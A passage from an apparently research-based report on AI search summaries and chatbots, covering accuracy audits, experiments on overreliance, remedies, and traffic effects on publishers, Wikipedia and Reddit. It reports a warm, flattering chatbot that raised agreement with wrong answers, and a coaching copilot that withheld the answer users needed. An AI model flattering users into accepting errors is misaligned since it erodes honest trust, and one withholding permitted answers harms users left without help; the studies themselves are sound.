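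Oumi's 9% is also the later result, from February 2026, while the EBU and BBC tested Gemini 2.5 Flash in mid-2025. Oumi found far fewer errors after Google changed models, so a newer model can easily explain a difference that seems to come from the format.

Longer answers also look worse when an audit counts answers with at least one mistake. In *Answer Bubbles*, AI Overviews averaged 83 words and Perplexity's answers averaged 190. If two systems wrote answers of these lengths and both made one mistake per 500 words, scattered at random, about 15% of the shorter answers and 32% of the longer ones would contain a mistake. The longer answers would look twice as unreliable, although any given sentence in them would be no more likely to contain a mistake.

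Auditors disagree about whether declining to answer is a failure. The Tow Center wanted assistants to decline when they couldn't find an article. NewsGuard counts a refusal as a failure to debunk, which is the main reason seven Chinese assistants failed 53% of the time in its August 2026 audit. A more cautious assistant could therefore do better on the Tow Center's test but worse on NewsGuard's.

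### Asking both the same questions

A fair comparison would put the same questions to ordinary Google search, AI Overviews and AI Mode on the same day. Most of the questions would be a random sample of real searches, with separate sets for breaking news and false premises. Graders would separately score the main answer, any other false claims and the citations, and would record refusals and missing summaries as separate outcomes. Some questions would continue for several turns and be compared with a matching series of ordinary searches.

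The researchers would also need to ask each question several times. Kirsten and colleagues found that answers to questions calling for "yes", "no" or "neither" changed within five minutes in up to 27% of cases. If researchers ask each question only once, as the Tow Center did, a system could score differently on another day.

Kirsten and colleagues put the same 4,706 queries to AI Overviews, ordinary Google search and several assistants, but they mostly compared sources, coverage and stability. They tested accuracy directly with 249 questions about capital cities. Every assistant got them all right, and AI Overviews made one mistake, giving Atlanta as the capital of the country of Georgia. The questions were too easy to show whether AI Overviews or the assistants are more accurate.

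NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a harder comparison. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. One question was neutral, and the other assumed the story was true, for example by asking why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They put all 30 questions to six assistants and four search engines, and examined the AI summaries from Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo.

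On average, the assistants debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. The summaries did so less often, but still more than half the time. NPR also found that, compared with ordinary search results, assistants left a false story completely unchallenged less often and summaries did so more often.

The scoring favored ordinary search. A page of links passed if at least one relevant result didn't simply repeat the false story, so a page with nine misleading links and one good one would pass, even though a real reader might open one of the nine. This makes the assistants' advantage over links more convincing. It also means the summaries may not be worse than links for someone who opens only one or two.

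The summaries also varied a lot. Google's debunked the stories most of the time, while Bing's usually failed to and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Which company makes the summary may matter as much as the choice between a summary and a chat. However, Bing showed summaries for fewer than half of the questions, so its result depends on fewer than 15 answers. After NPR shared the failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing summaries for them.

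Google objected that the questions were rare and that many "failed" answers still gave useful context and links. Using rare questions does limit what the test can show about everyday searches. The objection about useful context is weaker when that context appears late in the answer. When asked about a false story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, Meta AI wrongly attributed it to a real French magazine and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

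NPR, the Tow Center, the EBU and BBC, and Kirsten and colleagues all tested Gemini, Google's separate chatbot. Their results are only indirect evidence about AI Mode, which searches in its own way. Google's products can differ even when they share a family of models. Which? compared AI Overviews with Gemini on questions that both had answered, and warned readers not to assume that the two work the same way.

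## Do people trust AI answers too much, and what makes them check?

Overreliance means accepting a wrong AI answer when checking would have exposed the mistake. Failing to check a correct answer isn't overreliance, and neither is believing a mistake that every available source repeats. The opposite error is rejecting a correct AI answer, which researchers call underreliance.

People who trust a wrong AI answer don't know that it is wrong, so asking them about it reveals little. Researchers instead plant a wrong answer and count how many people accept it. They also need a comparison group that doesn't see the AI answer, because some people would have got the answer wrong anyway.

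### When a summary gives the wrong answer

Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell Me?*, gave each of 261 people one of three medical questions: whether melatonin helps with jet lag, whether antioxidants help women who have trouble conceiving, or whether traction helps low back pain. Systematic reviews have found that melatonin helps and the other two treatments do not. One group saw a page of ordinary search links. Another saw the same kind of page with an AI summary on top, which the researchers had rigged to give the wrong answer. A third had the rigged summary and a chatbot that coached them in judging sources, one of the remedies discussed below.

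With links alone, 65.9% of people answered correctly, compared with 43.2% of those shown the rigged summary. The summary therefore misled about 23 people in every 100, since about 34 of the 57 who answered wrongly would have done so with links alone. Both groups were almost equally confident, at about 5.3 on a seven-point scale, so people had no sense that anything was wrong.

A wrong summary seems to do most harm when nothing else on the page contradicts it. Only about nine of the 85 people with the melatonin question got it wrong, although most participants in the study had a page with the rigged summary. Many probably knew about melatonin already, and search results that gave only "yes" as the answer to the medical question were about twice as common as those that gave only "no". For the two treatments that don't work, the rigged summary and many of the search results gave "yes" as the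 answer, and most people got it wrong.

Participants also had to answer yes or no, which hides an effect that appears when people can decline to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes an experiment that allowed this. People with access to mostly wrong AI advice replaced "I don't know" with answers that were more often incorrect, and felt more confident about them, even when the researchers rewarded accuracy. For a question about medicines, "I don't know" is often the best answer, because the person then asks a pharmacist.

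### When a summary tells only one side

A summary can also influence people through what it leaves out. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 American adults a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had 12 results in random order: four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. Most participants also saw a summary of about 100 words, drawn from those results, that covered only the benefits or only the harms. The comparison group saw the same results without a summary.

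Afterwards, participants rated their attitude, their intention to consume or use the product, and their support for related policies, each on a six-point scale. The table shows the average shift towards the summary's position, compared with the group that had no summary.

| | Benefits-only summary | Harms-only summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.38 points | 0.40 points |
| Intention | 0.15 (could be chance) | 0.35 |
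| Policy support | 0.06 (could be chance) | 0.34 |

The main test, which combined the two kinds of summary, showed a significant effect on all three outcomes. When each kind was tested separately, only the harms summaries clearly changed intentions and policy support. But the two kinds did not differ significantly when compared directly, so the experiment doesn't establish that warnings persuade people more than good news does.

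A shift of 0.4 points is 8% of the scale's full range. That is small for one person, but a search engine that leaned the same way on a contested question would have this effect on many people.

Some participants saw the summary at the top of the page and others saw it in the middle. The top position strengthened the summary's effect on attitudes, mainly for summaries about harms, where it added about a quarter of a point. Position had no detectable effect on intentions or policy support.

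People who trusted AI more tended to change their attitudes more. The benefits summaries reliably changed attitudes only among people who rated their trust in AI above about 3.4 out of 6, while the harms summaries changed attitudes at any level of trust. However, participants gave this rating after seeing the page, so a convincing summary could have raised it.

The results below the summary gave both sides equal space, so a reader who weighed them all would have had little reason to change their mind. In that sense, people relied on the summary too much. But they couldn't open any results, hadn't chosen the question, and saw invented web addresses that didn't help them judge a source's reliability. They also answered right afterwards, so the experiment can't show whether the new attitudes lasted.

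### When an AI answer replaces the links

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) measured both the benefit and the danger of an AI answer in one experiment. They asked 90 people to choose delivery vehicles for a business. In each of five tasks, participants compared two SUVs and picked the one with more cargo space relative to its length. Some used a search engine built on Bing, and others used a tool built on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022. The tool answered in prose but couldn't search the web or take follow-up questions, so it was more like a chatbot's first reply than like AI Mode.

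The researchers picked the last pair of vehicles because GPT-3.5 tended to get one of them wrong. GPT-3.5 gave the Toyota 4Runner's cargo space with the rear seats up, but the task required the figure with them down.

| | Search engine | AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Correct on the four easy tasks | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Correct on the task with the planted difficulty | 93% | 47% |
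| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 3.10 | 4.41 |

On the easy tasks, the AI tool was twice as fast and just as accurate. On the last task, 30 people asked it a single question. It gave 23 of them a wrong answer, and all 23 then chose the wrong vehicle. Nobody who saw a wrong answer asked about the figure again, although the boot size was oddly small for a large SUV. Both groups rated their results about equally reliable.

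The break-even calculation for unchecked summaries works here too. Over the five tasks, the tool saved about nine minutes and caused nearly half an extra mistake per person:

9 minutes ÷ 0.46 extra mistakes ≈ 20 minutes per mistake

Using the tool without checking its answers would be worthwhile only if choosing the wrong vehicle lost the business less than 20 minutes. This result depends on the researchers having made one task in five difficult. A current model would probably answer the 4Runner question correctly, but its rarer mistakes could be just as hard to notice.

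The tool also gave no sources, and some participants complained about that. Citations should make checking easier, but only for people who open them.

### Does a friendly chatbot win too much trust?

People who find ChatGPT more human-like also tend to trust it more. *Personality over Precision* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2025) surveyed 173 Americans, of whom 113 used both ChatGPT and Google every day and 60 used only Google daily. On a five-point scale, the daily ChatGPT users rated it 4.3 for trustworthiness and 4.0 for human-like qualities, while the other group rated it 3.5 and 3.0.

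The daily ChatGPT users also agreed more that they would prefer ChatGPT for its ease of use or human-likeness "despite incorrect or misleading information". Their average was about 3.5, slightly above neutral, compared with 2.4 to 2.7 for the others. Saying they would give up some accuracy is different from failing to notice a mistake. The survey also can't show whether a human-like manner wins people's trust or whether people come to see a tool they trust and use every day as more human.

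The same researchers then ran an experiment, reported in *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026). They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the page. Half of the chatbot answers each person saw were wrong. One group had a neutral chatbot and the other had a warm one, which opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to keep exploring the topic. Both chatbots gave the same facts and links, and everyone could search the web or ask another chatbot.

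Warmth roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with a wrong answer. The estimated effect was nearly as large for correct answers but narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057, against 0.030 for wrong answers). The paper emphasises that only the effect for wrong answers was significant, but the simplest reading is that warmth makes people agree more in general, which helps when the chatbot is right and hurts when it is wrong.

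The evidence for even that is modest. Across all the questions, the effect of warmth on agreement was not statistically significant, and warmth had no clear effect on how many questions people got right. Participants also saw limited contrast between the chatbots, rating the neutral one 4.8 out of 7 for warmth and the warm one 5.7. Only seven people mentioned the chatbot's warmth when they explained how they had decided what to trust, and four of them counted it against the chatbot.

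### Who checks, and does it help?

The warmth experiment tracked which pages people visited and found that checking was mostly habit. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never did. People were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right, so they weren't picking out the doubtful answers to look up, which would have been a sensible use of limited time.

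They also almost never used the chatbot's citations. Only 1% of the ordinary web pages they visited were pages the chatbot had linked to. Most of those who checked ran their own search, which brings in independent sources but doesn't show whether the cited page supports the answer.

In a study by Yazan and colleagues, participants who trusted chatbots were much less likely to visit other websites. The researchers conclude that people's existing trust determines whether they check, but they measured trust after participants had answered the questions. The chatbot was wrong half the time, so people who looked things up could have discovered its errors and lowered their trust ratings. *How does AI chat change search behaviors?* (2023), an early study of chat alongside search, supports the idea that people arrive with different attitudes to chat AI. One participant was sceptical partly because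 of news stories about it, while another mostly trusted the chat where it agreed with what they already knew.

Checking didn't reliably lead to better answers. In the warmth experiment, people who visited more ordinary websites were no more accurate. This is partly because, for each wrong answer, the researchers chose the most common misleading one in the search results, so someone who checked could easily find a page that repeated the chatbot's mistake. By a strict definition, accepting such an answer isn't always overreliance.

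People who tended to consult other AI tools did better overall, and the researchers suggest using such tools to verify answers. But participants were no more accurate on questions where they consulted AI sources more than they usually did, so those who tended to use these tools may simply have been better searchers.

Participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were less likely to accept its answer, which protected them when it was wrong but also led them to reject correct answers. In contrast, participants who knew more terms such as "hallucination" and "token" did better when the chatbot was wrong and not significantly worse when it was right.

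*Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025), a smaller study, followed 22 people through four tasks each and let them move freely between web search and chat. Those who used only chat for a task almost never checked the answer, while those who used both tools checked more often. Some of that difference is to be expected, because using a second tool is itself a way to check the first. Across the 88 sessions, the correlation between checking and answering correctly was 0.03, which is practically zero. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest benefit from checking, but a large one is unlikely.

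Poor checking can make matters worse. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues (2024) in which searching online about false news stories made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate them as true. For a question about cold remedies, the manufacturer's leaflet is therefore a better check than several forum posts that agree with the AI answer.

### What does it mean when people click nothing?

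The most quoted figure on trust in AI Mode, Google's chat assistant, comes from Citation Labs, a marketing company. *The Funnel's New Gatekeeper* reports that 64% of AI Mode participants clicked nothing while drawing up a shortlist for a major purchase. The report also advises brands on getting into AI-written shortlists, and that advice is worth more if buyers accept the shortlists without question.

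The study recorded 48 Americans as they chose televisions, laptops, washing machines with dryers, or car insurance, usually for an imaginary friend. The 64% is a share of 149 tasks, although the report's summary describes it as a share of people. The report gives the share of shortlists that came straight from the AI answer as 74% in one place and 88% in another, but its detailed breakdown, 117 of 147 tasks, works out at 80%.

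The study used ordinary Google search only for laptops and insurance, so those two products allow the fairest comparison. For these products, people clicked nothing in about 77% of AI Mode tasks and 11% of search tasks. They took their shortlist directly from an AI answer in 88% of AI Mode tasks and 21% of search tasks. Each person did the search tasks after two AI Mode tasks, so practice or fatigue may have affected the comparison, but such a large gap probably reflects a real difference in behaviour.

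The lack of clicks is still weak evidence of misplaced trust. None of the tasks had a right answer, so nobody knows whether the people who clicked nothing chose worse products. Many had no need to click, because AI Mode often showed prices and shops within the answer. Participants understood the price correctly in 28 of the 33 washer and dryer tasks where the analysts could judge this. Others already knew the brands, and that familiarity was a deciding factor in 55% of laptop tasks. Participants also weren't spending any money, and they were told to narrow down the options, not to make a final choice.

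*How generative AI is transforming consumer decision making*, from the German market research institute NIM, describes a much larger experiment, which randomly assigned 1,503 Americans to use ChatGPT or Google to find the best of three smartphones or theme parks by set criteria. According to Yazan and colleagues, the ChatGPT users visited fewer websites and chose no worse than the Google users.

The insurance tasks offer better evidence of misplaced trust. An insurer can't quote a premium without details such as the driver's age, record and home state, so the figures in AI Mode were only general estimates. In 10 of the 16 insurance tasks that the analysts could judge, participants treated these estimates as real prices. AI Mode listed dollar amounts for some insurers and percentage discounts for others, and one participant chose between insurers on that basis. Asking for one actual quote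 would have shown these participants that the figures didn't support their conclusions.

In nine of the search tasks, people relied mainly on an AI Overview. Their shortlist consisted of options the summary had suggested in eight of those tasks, and they checked at least one option elsewhere in only three. Nine tasks are far too few to settle the question, but they suggest that people who take their answer from a summary may behave much like people in AI Mode, even though the links are directly below the summary.

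### Which remedies have worked?

Marking doubtful figures has had the best results so far. In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues gave 120 people an AI tool based on GPT-3, an older model that gave a probability for each word or number it wrote. One group saw plain text. Another saw measurements coloured red if their probability was 50% or less, and green if it was higher. A third group saw the red marks but not the green ones.

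On the difficult task, where the first answer was usually wrong, 26% of people who saw plain text chose the right vehicle, compared with 58% of those who saw marks in both colours and 53% of those who saw only red marks. The marks helped because they led people to ask again. Among participants whose first question covered the whole comparison, 15 of the 31 who saw coloured marks asked a follow-up question on this task, compared with 2 of the 19 who saw plain text. On an easy task, where the answer was right, 5 of 24 people with coloured marks and 2 of 19 with plain text followed up, so the marks caused little needless checking.

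The paper reports "some additional time" for the groups that saw the marks. Tasks took less than two minutes with the tool in the first experiment, so an extra question probably adds about a minute. That is worthwhile, since the marks doubled the share of right answers on a difficult task and participants didn't rate the marked version significantly worse.

However, conditions were close to ideal. The researchers made sure that mistakes would tend to appear in red and that a second question would bring up the correct figure. Even with the marks, more than 40% of participants chose the wrong vehicle. A real model can be wrong even when its confidence is high, and a green mark on a false number might discourage people from checking it. Model confidence is also harder to judge on complex questions than on a single measurement. The experiment shows that people would use the kind of warning Kagi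 wanted in 2023, but it doesn't show that a search engine could make that warning reliable.

Software can also express doubt in words. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists an experiment by Kim and colleagues that attached either first-person or impersonal expressions of uncertainty to wrong medical answers. Spatharioti and colleagues report that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced overreliance, though how well they worked depended on the exact wording. This complicates the idea that chatbots should sound less personal, because "I'm not sure" gives the reader information about the answer, unlike "Amazing question!" Dropping compliments and emojis takes none of the user's time, and the warmth experiment suggests it might help, but one modest result doesn't prove it.

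Moving a summary down the page also adds little time, but it helped only partly in the experiment with mock results pages. Placing the summary in the middle weakened its effect on attitudes but made no detectable difference to intentions or policy support. The experiment used one-sided summaries, so it doesn't show whether people would catch more factual errors if the links came first.

The most ambitious remedy was the chatbot in the experiment with rigged medical summaries. Bink and colleagues designed this "copilot" to teach people to judge sources themselves. It asked people how they would assess a website and encouraged them to compare what different sites said, but it wouldn't answer the medical question.

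| | Links only | Wrong summary | Wrong summary and copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 65.9% | 43.2% | 52.2% |
| Opened at least one result | 85.2% | 64.2% | 42.4% |
| Average confidence, out of 7 | 5.33 | 5.27 | 5.08 |

People with the copilot did 9 percentage points better than those with only the wrong summary, but in groups of 81 and 92 people, a gap that size could easily be chance. The researchers describe the copilot group as matching the group with links, because the difference wasn't statistically significant under their strict threshold. But the copilot group was still nearly 14 points behind the group with links, so the study is better read as finding no clear benefit from the copilot.

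It was much clearer that the copilot took up people's time. Conversations with it lasted about three minutes on average, in a study the researchers expected to take seven minutes in total. Nearly everyone who used it did so before searching, and more than half of the group then opened no results. People who opened a result were right 62% of the time, compared with 40% for those who didn't. More careful people may open more pages anyway, but the copilot seems to have used up time and patience that people could have spent on the sources.

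Some participants valued the coaching, and one said it "made me think rather than just searching without thinking". Others wanted an answer: "this isnt helping, if i knew that i wouldnt need you". The copilot also couldn't see the results page, so it could only give general advice, not point out that a particular result contradicted the summary. The red marks in the vehicle experiment were more useful because people could see which figure to check and could then check it themselves.

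## What changes when summaries are removed or search becomes a chat?

When Agarwal and Sen hid Google's AI Overviews in a field experiment, people visited more websites and were just as satisfied with Google. Satisfaction dropped sharply when the researchers replaced the results page with AI Mode for every search. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) describes the experiment. The researchers revised their figures in June 2026. *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) summarises the revision, and PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports it in detail.

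### How the experiment worked

Agarwal and Sen recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, and their browsing history had to show regular use. Of the 3,710 people who started the screening survey, 1,065 took part. Each installed a desktop browser extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks in January and February 2026.

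The extension randomly assigned people to three groups. One group of 396 used Google as normal. For another 374, it removed every AI Overview and moved the rest of the page up. The remaining 295 got AI Mode whenever they searched.

Over 95% of people in the first two groups said afterwards they had noticed no change or weren't sure. This makes the comparison more reliable, because people who know something is missing may click differently or complain. It is weaker evidence that nobody valued the summaries, because Google showed one for only about 41% of the searches, so a page without one looked normal.

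### What happened to clicks

| | Ordinary Google | Summaries hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Searches that triggered a summary** | | |
| Clicks to outside websites, per search | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Searches with no such click | 73% | 54% |
| **Searches that didn't (April draft)** | | |
| Clicks to outside websites, per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Searches with no such click | 50% | 47% |

The clicks in the table are organic, meaning they exclude advertisements. On searches that triggered a summary, showing it reduced organic clicks by 39.8% and increased zero-click searches by 34.5%. About 19 more searches in every 100 ended without a visit to an outside site. Clicks on advertisements didn't change measurably.

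The lower half of the table is a placebo check. When Google had no summary to show, the extension had nothing to hide, so the two groups should have behaved alike. A large difference there would have suggested that something other than hiding summaries was affecting the results, such as the extension slowing down the page or one group happening to include people who click more. The small differences in this half of the table could easily be due to chance.

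*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* found that people clicked a result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. It does not claim that summaries caused the difference, because Google may show them mostly for questions that lead to few clicks anyway. But in the experiment, searches that triggered a summary led to nearly as many clicks as other searches once the summary was removed, so for these participants, at least, the summary itself explains most of the gap.

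The effect came from summaries at the very top of the page, where Google put more than 87% of them. Hiding those raised clicks by 88%, while hiding summaries lower down made no measurable difference. This doesn't prove that moving a summary down would restore the clicks, because Google decides where each summary goes and may place them differently for different kinds of question.

The 39.8% loss applies only to searches that triggered a summary, which were about 41 in every 100. Each of those lost 0.25 clicks on average, or about 10 clicks per 100 searches of all kinds. People using ordinary Google made 53 clicks per 100 searches, so they would have made about 63 without summaries. The overall loss was therefore about 16%, and it will grow if Google shows summaries more often.

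Agarwal and Sen also found no change in how often people searched, but this result is less precise. In the April draft, people using ordinary Google averaged 98 searches over the two weeks, and those without summaries made five fewer. Allowing for chance, the true difference could range from about 22 fewer searches to 12 more.

### Why didn't satisfaction change?

After the two weeks, participants rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and how easy it was to find. People with and without summaries gave almost identical ratings, around 4 out of 5 on each question. Agarwal and Sen call these "precisely estimated nulls", meaning the data rule out all but small differences.

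In *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Seufert asked the researchers why people would use AI summaries so much and not miss them. Agarwal answered that people read whatever is at the top of the page. If it is a summary, they get their answer there, and if it is a link, they open it and are equally happy. Agarwal also warned that a survey after two weeks could fail to detect a small gain in convenience.

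Such a gain could easily be too small to remember. In the April draft, people without summaries made about 7.6 extra visits to websites over the two weeks. If each visit took a minute longer than reading a summary, summaries would have saved them about half a minute a day. Few people would change their rating of Google over that, though it would add up across billions of users.

The study's advance registration, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), lists time on the search page and scrolling among the main outcomes, but the April draft reports neither. Without those results, equal satisfaction doesn't rule out time savings from summaries.

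The ratings also don't measure whether people found correct answers. In the experiment with the rigged medical summary, people made more mistakes but felt about as confident. Summaries could have made Agarwal and Sen's participants more or less accurate without affecting their satisfaction.

Phone users might react differently, because a summary fills more of a small screen and opening several pages is more awkward. A good summary could save them more effort, and a bad one could get in the way more. Two weeks is also a short time to change a habit. The researchers swapped the first two groups after the main experiment and again found more clicks when summaries were hidden, but that doesn't show what people would do after a year. Sen told Seufert that people might learn to scroll past summaries, or might move to AI Mode and click even less.

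### Were the lost clicks worth anything?

Google says that the clicks people still make from pages with AI Overviews are "higher-quality clicks". Liz Reid, who runs Google Search, argues that the summaries mainly replace shallow visits. According to PPC Land, Reid's example is a reader who would only have skimmed a headline and left. Reid says someone ready to spend ten minutes on a long article won't accept a summary instead.

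If that is right, hiding the summaries should bring back many shallow visits and lower the average quality of visits. For every 100 searches that triggered a summary, people made 37 clicks when it was shown and 62 when it was hidden, so the summary would have prevented about 40% of the clicks made without it. If people quickly left 30% of the pages they would have visited even with a summary, and 60% of the extra ones, hiding the summaries would raise the share of quick exits from 30% to 42%.

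Agarwal and Sen measured how often people pressed the back button to return to the results, how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything else, and how long they stayed. On all three measures, visits were about the same with and without summaries. This is good evidence against the idea that AI Overviews mostly remove worthless visits.

It doesn't fully disprove Google's claim, because Google may be measuring something else. The researchers couldn't see whether people later bought something or subscribed. They also had too few clicks on links inside the summaries to judge those clicks separately. Such clicks, which Agarwal and Sen put at about 8% of all clicks, could be unusually valuable. Google has far more data on this than outside researchers, but Sen hadn't seen any that would settle the question.

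A long visit isn't always good for the user, either. Someone may spend five minutes on a page because it is interesting or because the opening hours are hard to find. The three measures show that the lost visits mattered to websites, but not that people were better off making them.

### AI Mode for every search

On a five-point scale, people in the AI Mode group rated their satisfaction 1.14 points lower than people using ordinary Google, the quality of information 1.15 points lower, and the ease of finding it 0.87 points lower. These differences are large, but many more people dropped out of this group than out of the others. Some uninstalled the extension, while others added a second one that forced Google to show plain web results. Agarwal and Sen therefore treat the results as exploratory.

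The drop-out probably makes AI Mode look better than it should. The ratings come only from people who stayed, and those who disliked AI Mode most had the strongest reason to leave. Suppose 60 of every 100 people stayed and gave an average rating of 2.9, while the 40 who left would have given 2.0. The average for all 100 would be about 2.5, so the drop in satisfaction from 4.0 would be about 1.5 points instead of 1.1.

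For clicks, the bias is probably in the opposite direction. People who stayed made 0.36 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.53 on ordinary Google. Those who left were probably the keenest to open links, so the average would have been higher if they had stayed. But the researchers counted a whole conversation as one search, including any clicks after follow-up questions, which makes the AI Mode figure higher than a count for each question would be. It is unclear which distortion is larger.

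The more serious problem is that nobody in this group could choose when to chat. About 18% of searches in the study were navigational, meaning that the person wanted a particular website, such as a bank's login page. A written answer only gets in the way of those searches. Someone who would happily use AI Mode to plan a holiday might still give it a low rating after two weeks without that choice.

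Navigational searches alone probably don't explain the whole drop. If people rated those searches 1 out of 5 and all others 4, the average would be about 3.5, well above the 2.9 that participants gave. But people don't rate a product by averaging their searches, and a daily annoyance can lower their opinion of the rest of it.

The group's ratings are therefore good evidence against replacing Google's results page with AI Mode as it was in early 2026, but not against offering AI Mode as an option. People using ordinary Google, who were much more satisfied, could still open AI Mode from its tab. No group had ordinary Google without that tab, so the experiment can't show whether having the option helped.

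### Chat as an option

*Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (Allu and Kagan, 2026) tested optional chat more directly. Allu and Kagan asked 362 people in New York and New Jersey to find the most appealing event in a catalogue of about 4,000 from Ticketmaster, which sells tickets to concerts, plays and sports. One group had a simple search box and menus for the date and type of event. Another had only a chatbot, and a third had both the menus and the chatbot.

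Afterwards, participants chose between a ticket to their event and amounts of money up to $50. One person in 20 received what they had chosen, so everyone had a reason to answer honestly.

| | Menus only | Chat only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average search time | 2.75 minutes | 3.57 minutes | 2.91 minutes |
| Satisfaction with the event, out of 7 | 5.88 | 5.32 | 6.04 |
| Average value placed on the event | $27.93 | $24.97 | $30.44 |

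People with only the chatbot took longest and were least satisfied. They also valued their events less than people with both tools did, although the difference in value between chat alone and menus alone could be due to chance. Adding chat to the menus brought no measurable harm and no clear benefit. The small advantages the table shows for having both tools could easily be due to chance.

People who wanted a particular artist, venue or team did as well with chat as with menus. Those who were just looking for something to do did worse with chat, which counts against the main argument for it, that conversation helps people who don't yet know what they want. Shah and Bender's mattress shopper learns what to look for by browsing, but without a menu these people had to guess what the catalogue contained. They often asked for kinds of event it didn't have, or searched too narrowly. They also put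 their effort into writing messages and then tended to pick one of the first suggestions.

However, the chatbot only turned each message into a search, listed the closest matches and added a short reply. An assistant that asked who was going and what they liked, as in the example of the student choosing a laptop, might help people explore more. Allu and Kagan found that newer models did no better than an old one. But all the models received the same list of events and differed only in how they worded the reply, so a better model could do little to improve the search.

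### Can AI answers lead to more reading?

Fewer clicks per search don't always mean less reading, because people may search more. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, studied 37,561 people who used the search box on The Washington Post's website in October and early November 2024. Some saw only ordinary results, while others also saw an AI answer above the results that cited up to five of the newspaper's articles.

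People with AI answers opened 18% fewer articles per search but searched 29% more often, so they opened about 6% more articles overall (1.29 × 0.82 ≈ 1.06). Many clicks also moved from the ordinary results to the articles cited in the answer.

Lee and colleagues also report that readers consumed 82% more information. The 6% figure is a better guide to actual reading, because the 82% counts every AI answer on the screen as consumed, whether or not anyone read it.

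The newspaper benefited from the extra searches because every link led to another of its own articles. Google's summaries draw on many websites, and a follow-up search keeps the user on Google. Agarwal and Sen also found no clear increase in searching to make up for the lost clicks. The Post's results show that a summary can work well for a publisher that runs its own search, but they give websites that depend on Google little reason to expect the same benefit.

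### Fewer visits to Wikipedia

Wikipedia is one of the sources that AI Overviews cite most often. In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) estimated how many search engine visits Wikipedia lost after Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024. They compared about half a million English articles with their German versions, and did the same with French. Google had not yet brought AI Overviews to Germany or France.

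The method, called difference-in-differences, uses the other language to estimate what would have happened without AI Overviews. For example, if search visits to an article fell by 10% in German and 15% in English, the English article would have had about 5.6% fewer visits than expected (0.85 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.944). The researchers would attribute that extra loss to AI Overviews.

In the October 2026 version of the study, English Wikipedia lost 5.45% of its search traffic relative to the German edition and 4.82% relative to the French, or roughly 100 million visits a month. Other research still cites an earlier version's estimate of about 15%, but the newer estimates should replace it.

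A loss of 5% is compatible with the 39.8% in the Chrome experiment, because a large effect on some searches can be a small one for a whole website. Many readers of English Wikipedia live outside the United States, and Google showed summaries for only some searches. If Americans' searches supplied 40% of the traffic and 30% of those searches brought up a summary (both figures are invented), and summaries prevented 40% of the clicks from those searches, the total loss would be 4.8%.

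The comparison is valid only if English and German traffic would have followed the same trend had Google changed nothing. If English speakers took up ChatGPT faster than German speakers in 2024, for example, English Wikipedia would have lost visits even without AI Overviews. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found no sign that the English decline began before May. But the estimated loss would no longer be distinguishable from zero if the underlying trends diverged each month by more than about 40% of the largest monthly shift seen before the launch, or about 35% in the comparison with French. A comparison with Japanese gave a much larger loss, 16.5%, which suggests that the estimate depends a good deal on which language English is compared with. The researchers give the Japanese comparison less weight because the audiences differ more and the period was shorter.

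Wikipedia's own figures are consistent with this but harder to interpret. Cyber Daily's *Wikipedia says AI is hurting traffic* (2025) reports that human visits from March to August 2025 were 8% lower than a year earlier. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, blamed both generative AI and social media, but there was no comparison group to separate their effects.

### More comments on Reddit

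Reddit, a site of discussion communities, seems to have gained from AI Overviews. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* compares ordinary communities with those for adult content. Google includes both in its search results but doesn't allow its summaries to cite the adult ones. After AI Overviews expanded to six more countries in August 2024, daily comments in ordinary communities rose by 12.0% relative to adult communities, and the number of people commenting rose by 12.3%.

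The gain in comments was 2.3 times as large in communities based on opinions and experience as in those based on facts. This makes sense because a summary can more easily replace a page that gives the capital of France than a discussion of what living in Paris is like. Someone who sees a line from that discussion may want to read the rest and join in.

After Google introduced AI Mode, most of the extra gain for experience-based communities disappeared. The extra gain in comments became slightly negative, and the extra gain in the number of people commenting fell by 59%. The researchers think people have less need to ask follow-up questions on Reddit when they can ask a chat assistant.

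That explanation is plausible, but the timing makes it doubtful. The data end in June 2025, only about three months after AI Mode opened as an opt-in experiment, so few people could have used it for long. Something else may have changed on Reddit or in Google's ranking in the same months.

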